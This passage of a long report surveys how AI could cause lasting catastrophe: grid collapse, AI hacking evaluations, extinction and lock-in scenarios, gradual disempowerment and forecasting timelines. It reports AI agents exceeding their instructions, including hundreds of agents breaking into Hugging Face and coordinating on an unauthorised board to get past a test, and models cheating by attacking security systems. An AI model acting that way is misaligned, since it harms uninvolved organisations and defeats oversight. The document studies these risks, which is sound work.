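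An expert investigation by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found that many interacting factors caused the collapse. One resembles a common-mode failure. Under Spanish rules, most renewable plants ran in a mode that did not respond to changes in voltage, so plants with different owners and equipment all failed to help control it in the same way. Some plants also had safety settings, meant to protect each plant individually, that disconnected them too early and together helped bring down the grid.

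Restarting the grid was difficult even though the equipment was undamaged. Several black starts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalucía, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Phone failures at local network companies and power plants slowed the work, so the investigators recommended at least 24 hours of backup communications. Spain and Portugal also had help from hydroelectric plants and from power lines to France and Morocco, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*. In a worldwide blackout, countries would have no working neighbouring grid to draw power from.

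A collapse that lasted a year would be about 550 times as long as the Spanish blackout. The quick recoveries are good evidence that grids can survive a loss of control or a sudden shutdown. They are weaker evidence that grids could recover from an attack that destroyed equipment across several continents, because nobody has had to recover from one.

### What AI can do to computer networks

The best public measurements of AI's hacking ability come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete all the steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version finished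 in 6 of 10 attempts the following month, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Ten attempts are too few to tell how much of that improvement was luck.

AISI also tests models on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial system that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as having seven steps. Mythos Preview failed in April because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment. In May the newer version became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

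Both simulations were much easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms had no consequences. AISI says its results do not show how well models would do against defended systems. But models are improving quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI also found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

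OpenAI has gone further in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra. In August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in the company's safety framework. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, OpenAI's first at that level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's evidence included complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

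Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation done with OpenAI, is somewhat more reassuring. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest category. Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. The two companies may disagree less than it seems, because they tested different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Neither company published a test on a working power station. Astra's rating is therefore strong evidence that it can break into ordinary software, but weaker evidence that it could cause a blackout.

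The security company Frenos tested AI models only on planning attacks on infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best of ten models produced workable plans against water and power systems in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts. The best open-weight model did so in 36.2 percent. The test gave the models the necessary information, and some of their plans left out essential steps or assumed access the models did not have.

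Actual attacks show a similar gap between entering a company and controlling its machinery. In January 2026, hackers used Claude against a Mexican water utility and found screens for monitoring its equipment, but failed to breach the controls. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026, in Chinese) describes a July campaign in which attackers used open-source AI agents to break into at least seven energy companies. They stole data and login details, but the article mentions no power cuts. It also reports no evidence linking AI to a recent series of attacks on small American water systems, most of which had left equipment exposed to the internet with weak passwords. Such systems are easy to attack even without AI, though AI would make them easier to find.

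### When agents exceed their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to work out how to get past the test.

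The incident shows that large numbers of AI agents can cooperate on an attack that nobody ordered. It also suggests that unauthorised action can be a common-mode failure, because if one agent decides that breaking into another company is a good way to finish its task, hundreds of copies may reach the same conclusion. The agents were not trying to do damage, but an agent working on a utility's network could switch off something important while pursuing a harmless goal.

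However, these agents had been told to hack, and most agents are not given that instruction. OpenAI also says the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, though it bases this on tests it ran afterwards. One of the investigators still called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last one people get.

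Evidence on whether newer models behave better is mixed. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Good behaviour in one kind of test may therefore not carry over to another. In a routine AISI test, agents also took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

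### When everyone relies on the same AI

Grid operators could use AI to forecast demand, control voltage and schedule repairs. If most of them bought the same model, an error by the model in an unusual situation might lead them all to make the same mistake within seconds. A bad update or an outage at the company that runs the model could also affect them all. No blackout has yet resulted from many utilities using the same AI, so the argument for this danger relies on comparison with other shared systems.

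Buying from several suppliers would help, but perhaps less than it appears to, because different models may learn from much of the same data and a few cloud companies own most of the computers they run on. An operator with a second system should check that it would still work if the first one's cloud provider failed.

The slower danger is that utilities stop employing people who can work without the AI. Hammer notes that remote connections already let a crew of two run a plant that once needed six. A utility can save money this way for years and may not realize it has too few people until it needs the other four.

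### What would limit the damage?

Manual operation has the best record of any defence. It worked twice in Ukraine and once in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where staff ran a water pumping station by hand after hackers took over a controller there in November 2023. Hammer found no case of a cyberattack blacking out the American grid or sending contaminated water to anyone's tap. Manual operation only works if there are enough staff and they know the equipment. Regular practice with the computers switched off would show whether both are true.

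Differences between water systems also protect them. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. The hackers behind the Aliquippa attack compromised at least 75 American controllers of the same make, but only about 34 of the systems they reached handled water or sewage. An attacker who wanted to cut off the whole country's water would have to repeat the work on many kinds of equipment.

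AI could make it easier to repeat such attacks. John Hultquist of Google told reporters that industrial systems used to be safe partly because few people understood them, and that attackers can now get this knowledge from an AI agent. Many operators have also neglected simple precautions. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in May 2024 that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had recently inspected were breaking basic cybersecurity rules.

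Defenders can use AI too, and some developers give them early access to the most capable models before a wide release. AISI spent two weeks using AI to search a copy of its research platform for flaws and fixed several real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A software company can often fix a flaw the same day, but a waterworks may have to wait until it can safely stop a pump, or may own a controller so old that its maker no longer issues fixes. AI that finds flaws faster therefore helps the owners of modern software more than it helps the owners of old machinery, at least until they replace it.

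Together, these defences make a regional outage lasting days much more likely than a worldwide collapse lasting years. To cause a worldwide collapse, an attack or fault would have to physically damage many different grids, and the damage would have to outlast both manual repairs and help from abroad. This is most plausible in a war, when attackers might hit many systems at once and also bomb the replacements that repair crews bring in.

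### Could people eat without electricity or industry?

If electricity failed worldwide for years, hunger would probably kill more people than anything else. Modern farms depend on factory-made fertiliser and pesticides, diesel for tractors and, in many places, electric pumps for irrigation.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much maize, rice, soybean and wheat yields would fall after a global loss of infrastructure. In the first year, while farmers could still ration their stocks of fuel and chemicals, yields would fall by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, the loss would be 35 to 48 percent. Some parts of Europe, Asia and the Americas could lose up to 75 percent, while most African countries would lose less because their farms use fewer industrial supplies.

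Halving the world's harvest would not necessarily starve half its people. *Redefining Agricultural Yields* (Cassidy et al., 2013) estimates that people directly eat 55 percent of the calories in the world's crops. Animals eat another 36 percent, and the rest goes to biofuel and other uses. If the harvest fell by 48 percent, the remaining 52 percent would nearly match what people now eat directly. People would have to give up most meat and milk before the animals had eaten the grain.

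Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues similarly considered it technically possible to feed everyone without industry. Their 2017 paper, *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled*, lists a computer virus among the possible causes of a global loss of electricity. This is only a claim about technical feasibility, since they calculated how much food people could produce, which is little guide to whether governments could still distribute it.

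Transport would be the hardest part. Grain could not reach a city hundreds of miles away if trucks had no diesel, and farmers might not sell it if buyers had no way to pay. Older methods could help, such as the wood gas that powered hundreds of thousands of European vehicles during the Second World War. But mechanics would have to convert the vehicles before food in the cities ran out, so planning and a stock of parts would matter more than the invention itself. Without such preparation, a collapse could kill a large share of humanity even though the surviving farms could have fed most of them. Killing everyone would be much harder because many people already grow food with little electricity or fuel. Whether the survivors could rebuild is a separate question.

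## Which of these catastrophes could be permanent?

People have recovered from past disasters because some survived, still knew how to support themselves and were free to rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines how AI could make recovery impossible by causing extinction, a collapse beyond repair or a lasting loss of human influence.

Their analysis is conceptual and contains no probability estimates, but it shows that a pandemic or blackout would cause a permanent loss only if safeguards failed to stop it, the harm spread worldwide, emergency measures failed, and survivors were then unable to recover. An argument for a permanent loss therefore needs separate evidence for each step.

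The total risk is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it becomes permanent, plus the chance of a permanent loss without any catastrophe, as in gradual disempowerment. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and people recover in 16 of them. Better safeguards then prevent 14 of the recoverable catastrophes and 2 of the permanent ones. People now recover from only half of the remaining catastrophes, down from 80 percent, but the number of permanent ones has fallen from 4 to 2. A disaster that people usually recover from can therefore be worth preventing even if it isn't the main existential danger.

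### Could a disaster kill everyone?

In 2025, three RAND researchers published a report on how AI could cause human extinction. One of them, Michael Vermeer, explained their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it with scenarios based on nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. They did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

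They found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they would not irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. This conclusion depends on the size of today's arsenals. The Debrief quotes another researcher, Dr Geist, who thought a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to.

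Pathogens were harder to dismiss. If one infected all 8 billion people and killed 99.99 percent of them, 800,000 would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, the disease would have to kill all but one person in 2 million. Reach matters as much as deadliness. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed 1 percent of the population would leave 80 million people alive.

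The total number of survivors is a little too reassuring, because the survivors might be far apart. A city of a million people would have about 100 survivors in the first case, who would have to find each other and food. A few thousand people on a remote island who never caught the disease would be better placed to recover.

RAND thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could not rule out extinction by this route or determine whether it was likely. They noted that a less deadly disease might be enough if the attacker also used nuclear weapons against the places where people survived.

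*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Even those epidemics left survivors, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could by itself cause human extinction. He thinks the most plausible extinction scenarios for engineered diseases also involve other causes.

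But future organisms might not behave like past diseases. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to efforts to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. They feared that the bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Keeping infected people out of a community might therefore not protect its crops.

The heating scenario came closest to disproving RAND's hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more powerfully than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make all of Earth too hot to live on. RAND called this a true extinction threat, but it was unclear what AI would add.

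In all three scenarios, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep working after the people who maintained it had died

A person who used AI to start a pandemic in order to kill everyone would have great trouble killing the last survivors. Someone or something would have to find the remaining communities after power stations and data centres had stopped, and the attacker might also be dead by then. Very few people would want to kill everyone. Even the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to wipe out humanity, planned for its own members to survive.

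The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with these dangers, replied that RAND should have started with how an AI could take control, rather than how it could kill everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory, because they only need to break its ability to resist. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could kill everyone later, by any method and at any pace. The Observatory also objected that an AI far more intelligent than people need not limit itself to the three methods RAND had studied.

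The Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it was, because it leaves out the soldiers who had already died and the German army that was already in the country. The occupation ended after five years because Germany's enemies outside the Netherlands kept fighting. But the reply is right that control can come before killing. If an AI or a small group gained unbreakable control of the whole world, the permanent loss would already have happened, even if no one died afterwards. RAND's study is therefore very useful for judging whether a pandemic could cause extinction, but of very little use for judging power concentration.

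### Could the survivors rebuild?

If 800,000 people survived and the population grew by 1 percent a year, it would return to 8 billion in about 930 years. At 0.1 percent, which is closer to the growth rate of many farming societies before industry, it would take about 9,200 years. Both periods are short compared with the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have existed.

RAND worried that a small population might not last that long, because another catastrophe could wipe it out. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their close ancestors have survived, that the chance of natural causes driving humans extinct in any year is less than 1 in 870,000. Over 9,200 years, the risk is at most about 1 percent. Early humans were also few, so their record is a fairly good comparison. But they knew how to live without shops or medicines, and they did not face the danger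 of leftover nuclear weapons and stored pathogens.

Survivors would have a great advantage over early humans because they would know what was possible. Nobody would need to rediscover that germs cause disease or that a spinning magnet can produce electricity. They would also have books and abandoned machines to study.

Practical skills would be easier to lose. Suppose 5,000 people in the world know how to run a certain industrial process, and one person in 10,000 survives. The chance that all 5,000 would die is about 61 percent. Farming is much safer because hundreds of millions of people do it. Survivors would therefore be more likely to lose the ability to make microchips than the ability to grow wheat, and they could go without microchips for centuries while they rebuilt.

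Fuel supply is a more serious objection. Industrial countries have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so survivors trying to industrialise again would have to dig deeper or rely more on wood, wind and water. However, ruined cities would contain large amounts of refined metal, and a small population would need far less of everything. No society has industrialised without cheap fossil fuels, so nobody knows whether one could. Scarcer fuel would probably slow recovery, but it is only weak evidence that recovery would never happen.

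A catastrophe would be much worse if it left conditions hostile for a long time. After a worldwide blackout, survivors would still have soil, seeds and the same climate, and hunger would ease once they could live on what they grew. If the greenhouse gases RAND describes were released, the climate would stay hostile for longer than any government has lasted. A disease that persisted in animals or soil could also return whenever people gathered in towns.

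Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society can keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to bring them together. That could greatly prolong a collapse, since an engineer can't repair a power station 500 miles away if she can't get there. It seems less likely to make a collapse permanent, because villages can organise themselves and then join with their neighbours, as people did before there were states.

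A civilisation that recovered with fewer people and different technology could still have a good future. Failing to recover for 500 years would be terrible, but it would not show that recovery was impossible. Infrastructure collapse is therefore the least likely of the four catastrophes to be permanent, unless something else stops people from rebuilding, such as a ruined environment or a power that destroys whatever they build.

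### How could AI keep a regime in place?

Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted 12 years. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove most of the causes that have ended such regimes. They think that if AI could do every job at least as well and as cheaply as any person, people could use it to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this would be possible, but say much less about whether anyone would do it.

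To be permanent, a regime would first have to preserve its founders' goals. Writing does this badly because later readers can't question the writer. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. A ruler could instead spend years explaining their wishes to an AI system, then store the system for later officials to consult. If scientists learned to copy human minds onto computers, the ruler could store a copy of their own mind.

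Stored data can become corrupted, but extra copies almost eliminate the problem. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of an error at a particular point, and the errors are unrelated. If a computer compares three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong result is about 1 in 3,400. With 11 copies, it is about 1 in 2 billion. Keeping the copies in different places prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

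Keeping the AI systems that run the regime loyal as they learn is harder. People's values shift with experience, and the same might happen to machines. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, tell it only what it needs to know, and then shut it down. It could also brief several copies differently and have them debate. It could periodically reset systems doing routine work to a tested state. If a subject made the systems doubt the regime's principles, the regime could keep them away from it, even if this meant giving up philosophy or new technology altogether.

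The three researchers are confident in their arguments about storing goals and defending the regime. They are less sure that AI would start with the intended goals or that its goals would never drift, so a ruler who wants to govern forever has to solve the alignment problem too.

### What has ended past regimes?

Old age is the most obvious limit on a dictator's rule. The economist Bryan Caplan, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, argues that replacing dead leaders was by far the largest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years. Both could be right, because the average dictator loses power to enemies, while a regime strong enough to defeat its enemies may still change when its founder dies. AI could eventually help develop medicine that extends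 a ruler's life, and an AI ruler would not age at all. But Sandberg's figure suggests that a longer life would do little for a ruler who still depended on disloyal generals.

Defection by soldiers and security forces has ended many regimes, and obedient machines would remove that danger. A popular revolt could still succeed against a loyal army if the rebels were strong enough, but it would have little chance against a regime that could manufacture more soldiers than there were people.

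New technology has also undermined rulers by spreading ideas they disliked, as when printing helped spread Protestantism. But a regime that already controlled most of the world's AI would probably be the first to use any new invention, and it might ban the ones it feared.

Of the causes that bring down regimes, foreign enemies are the one AI does least to remove. Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without invading. Caplan thinks Soviet officials lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost stopped using guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

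Finnveden and colleagues deal with foreign enemies by assuming that a regime dominates the world, or that most of the major powers agree to create one. They point out that a world government has only recently become technically possible, so its absence so far is weak evidence that none will appear. That is reasonable, but their case for permanence depends heavily on this assumption. A ruler who controls one country could replace every disloyal official with a machine and still lose a war. The victor might then install a better government or take over the machines.

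A regime that controlled the world would need only enough surveillance to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space. It could also become stable in stages. A ruler might secure a few decades in power, use that time to secure a few centuries, and decide much later what to make permanent.

The same tools could protect a good society. A democracy might use them to guarantee that people could always vote, while leaving voters free to change everything else. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability of this kind may be necessary, because if anything can change, a dictator can eventually take power.

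### Is gradual disempowerment reversible?

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people slowly lose influence to AI, and no ruler repairs the system whenever it weakens. This makes it harder to explain why people could never take their power back. Sienicki and Sienicki count handing over decisions as a permanent loss only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

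A legal right to switch the AI off would not be enough. If a tax office had dismissed its human staff, officials could still unplug the AI, but the government would then have no income until it had trained new people. A determined government could manage this, though it might take a few years and a great deal of money. If hospitals, farms and power stations had all made the same change, a shutdown would hurt the public far more than the companies that sold the AI. Shutting down one system might also achieve little, because others would carry on with the same work.

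A loss that is very hard to reverse is unlikely to be reversed in any particular year, but this alone does not make it permanent. If reformers had a 1 percent chance of success each year, they would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding within 300 years. For the loss to last, the yearly chance of reversal has to fall almost to zero and stay there.

For a catastrophe to be permanent, something would have to lower the chance of recovery. Automated police could make protest hopeless. People might forget how to run essential services, or become so content that nobody wanted to run them. Finnveden and colleagues also think the world's values might stop changing without anyone planning it, if people no longer died, nothing was left to invent, and AI faithfully served its owners' existing goals.

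Reformers would have to restore human influence before some development made that impossible. Suppose that each year they have a 1 percent chance of succeeding, and there is a 2 percent chance of such a development. The loss of influence would then have about a two in three chance of becoming permanent. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows why a situation that people could still correct might be very dangerous.

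Gradual disempowerment probably has no single point of no return. A school system could go back to human teachers long after an army had lost the ability to fight without AI. The army matters more, because people who still control the use of force can reverse other mistakes. If AI systems used force to prevent reform, the outcome would be hard to distinguish from an AI takeover, unless they were acting for their owners, in which case it would be power concentration. The case for permanence is strongest when gradual disempowerment ends in one of these two outcomes, and weaker when the only obstacle to reversing it is the expense.

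### Is permanent tyranny as bad as extinction?

Extinction is certain to be permanent, whereas even the most secure regime might fall. Someone who cares about the total value of the future could compare the two on the scale from the first section, where a free future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If a tyranny has a 5 percent chance of giving way to a free future, that chance adds 5 points to its expected value. The tyranny is then better than extinction unless life under it is worth less than about minus 5.

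Whether such a regime would be worse than extinction therefore depends mainly on how bad life under it would be. If a ruler kept people healthy and entertained but denied them any say, their lives might still be well worth living, and extinction would then be worse. A ruler who tortured large numbers of people could make the future much worse than extinction, especially if the regime spread to other planets and lasted for millions of years. If Finnveden and colleagues' argument is right, either kind of ruler could last longer, which makes both possibilities more important.

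Other people reject this way of adding up value. Greaves mentions views that do not treat early extinction as enormously bad. On those views, a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction, since it would harm one generation after another. Someone who thinks freedom matters far more than comfort might say the same even of permanent rule by the kind ruler.

People also disagree about giving decisions to AI that really does share human values. The RAND researcher Dr Boudreaux, quoted in The Debrief, said AI could be an existential risk without killing anyone if people stopped doing meaningful things and lost their connection to each other. Davidson compares human control to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions, which suggests that leaving them to such an AI might be better.

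The two views differ more in theory than they need to in practice. In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, people can have meaningful influence without approving every action, as long as they can challenge decisions, change the goals and end the arrangement. Most people already rely on doctors and pilots in this way. Delegating to AI on those terms would not be a permanent loss of control, though it would leave Boudreaux's concern about meaningful lives unresolved.

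Giving up the right to reverse decisions is much harder to defend, even for someone who cares only about results. Nobody could be certain that the AI was well aligned, and people's ideas about what is good might improve. Keeping the right would do little harm if the AI was as good as it seemed, and could prevent a catastrophe if it was not. The best counterargument is that future voters or rulers might use the right to do something terrible. A society might reasonably make a few decisions irreversible, such as a ban on weapons that could end civilisation, but that is very different from making all of them irreversible.

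The conditions for permanence differ greatly across the four pathways. A regime would have AI working constantly to keep it in power, while the harm from a pandemic or blackout would tend to fade unless something prolonged it.

| Pathway | Worst outcome | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | A worldwide dictatorship that nobody can remove | AI stays loyal to the regime's goals, machines replace everyone who might defect, and no free rival remains |
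| Gradual disempowerment | People survive, perhaps in comfort, with no influence over the future | People lose the skills, institutions and control of force they would need to reverse it, and the yearly chance of reform stays close to zero |
| Engineered pandemic | Human extinction | Disease or a later attack reaches even isolated communities, or the few survivors cannot sustain themselves |
| Infrastructure collapse | Mass starvation and the loss of technological civilisation | A ruined environment, a hostile power or a lack of usable resources prevents every later attempt to rebuild |

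## How soon could each happen, and what warning would there be?

"How soon could AI cause a catastrophe?" can mean when AI will be capable enough, how long events will take once they begin, or when the point of no return will pass. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, separates these times because people often confuse them. He quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who was very worried in late 2026 that humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". An OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction, while others mean something like gradual disempowerment.

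Harm and the point of no return can be far apart. In a blackout, the harm starts within seconds, but people might have weeks or months to restore power before hunger killed the engineers who could do it. People have less time to stop a pandemic. If infections doubled every five days, 100 cases would become about 1.6 million in ten weeks. If people also spread the disease before they felt ill, officials could lose the chance to contain it before they knew it existed, though isolated communities might still protect themselves.

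A coup could be over in a day, but the point of no return might have passed years earlier, when someone built a hidden loyalty into the AI systems that an army was about to buy. In gradual disempowerment, people might not agree on whether that point had passed. One reader responded to Lifland's remark by asking "what if we already lost control 3 months ago?", and nobody has a test that would answer this.

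### How the danger changes over the years

An engineered pandemic or an attack on infrastructure could happen in any year. The annual risk rises as AI makes attackers more capable and falls as defences improve.

A coup is most likely during a window when one group's AI is far ahead of everyone else's. If a company made two years of progress every year while its rivals made one, its lead would grow by a year every year. If the rivals also sped up, or stole its methods, the window might never open. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that if American companies soon build an AI that outperforms human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it. Another window could open when armies replace soldiers with machines, and stay open until people had proof that the machines would refuse to help with a coup.

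Gradual disempowerment builds up over years or decades, and no single year has to look dangerous. Each office that stops training staff makes the next decision to rely on AI easier.

### What AI can do now

Some of the necessary capabilities already exist. Developers take precautions on the assumption that their best models could help novices make known biological weapons, and OpenAI has rated one model Critical for hacking. A government could use today's AI for surveillance and selective prosecution. But AI cannot yet replace an army, a civil service or most workers.

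AI that does AI research could bring those capabilities much sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how close such AI is. A small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People still control the research, but METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

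The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic may therefore have been partly catching up with its rivals. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Luisa Rodriguez) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, by treating part of the rise as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. It adds that METR relied more on other evidence. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

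### When could AI replace AI researchers?

Lifland and several co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that publishes regular updates. In August 2026 the group used a simple calculation to estimate when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guessed that AI was already making programmers twice as fast, and that the company would reach this point when AI made them 20 times as fast. He also guessed that the gain (the multiple minus one) was doubling every five months. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

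The estimated date depends heavily on the guesses used. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees reported working four times as fast, and starting from that figure gives September 2027. Keeping Kokotajlo's starting figure but doubling the gain every ten months gives early 2030.

The forecasts have also moved quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts changed little in the August update, but a great deal after METR's November report. Lifland and colleagues now all expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI that it would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland had previously estimated about 2030. The group also sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately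 slows development.

The chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. That is a good reason to change the model, but the forecast moved three years largely because of one report and could move back just as quickly. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at not far below 50 percent.

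Data on everyday work supports a slower forecast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than influential forecasts implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear right answers. METR studied only Anthropic, and Naam had little data from that company, so both could be right. AI might be speeding up progress much more on tasks that are easy to grade than on messy work.

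Some of the AI Futures Project's own figures also allowed for a long wait. In August Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, gave automated coding a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 20 percent chance of arriving after January 2035, assuming development went as fast as technically feasible. He made the forecast before METR's report, and is now among those who expect AI to overtake human researchers in 2027.

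### Which would come first?

If AI automates AI research in 2027, one company could gain a huge lead before any army has automated. Its chief executive could then build secret loyalties into new models within months, although factories would still have to build the robots to replace soldiers. Power concentration would become as urgent as pandemics and cyberattacks. Gradual disempowerment might not have time to happen, because an AI takeover or a human power grab could come first.

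Faster progress would also hurt defenders who depend on physical work. AI might soon help an expert design a worse disease, but factories would still need time to make respirators, and water utilities would have to replace old controllers one at a time.

Even if AI that can do most jobs is still decades away, AI only somewhat better than today's could help someone cause a pandemic or attack infrastructure at any point before then. People could also lose a lot of influence in that time as AI took over one job after another. A coup that needed machines to replace soldiers would probably have to wait, although an elected leader could start dismantling checks on their power much earlier. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do most jobs therefore matter most for power concentration, and least for whether pandemics and cyberattacks are an immediate concern.

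### Would anyone recognise the warning signs?

A warning can fail even when a company has decided in advance what to watch for, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. The company had set a threshold at the point where AI let it make two years of progress in one year. By that point, it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR estimated 1.97 using the company's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, adding only that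 it was evaluating the implications. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, so a company that waits for clear proof that it has crossed such a threshold will probably act late.

Outsiders would usually find out even later. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of progress because most research happens inside AI companies. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a fair reason, but it gives the people who can best see a growing lead a reason to hide it.

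Other signs of power concentration would be easier to see from outside. An army might buy machines that obey one official, or a government might replace staff who refuse orders with AI that always obeys. A company might let fewer and fewer people use its best models, though it could have good safety reasons for that. An AI that was secretly loyal to one person or group might show no sign of it.

To detect gradual disempowerment, economists can watch labour's share of income and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. Officials could test whether a hospital or tax office can still work for a week without AI. Voters could ask whether electing a different government still changes policy. But people may ignore these warning signs while incomes rise and services improve. The AI Futures Project expected AI to become a much bigger public concern by mid-2026, but the survey it was tracking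 showed no increase. The group counts this as its biggest forecasting error, though it suspects that it chose a poor measure. Still, AI can clearly improve a great deal without a matching rise in the kind of concern the survey measures.

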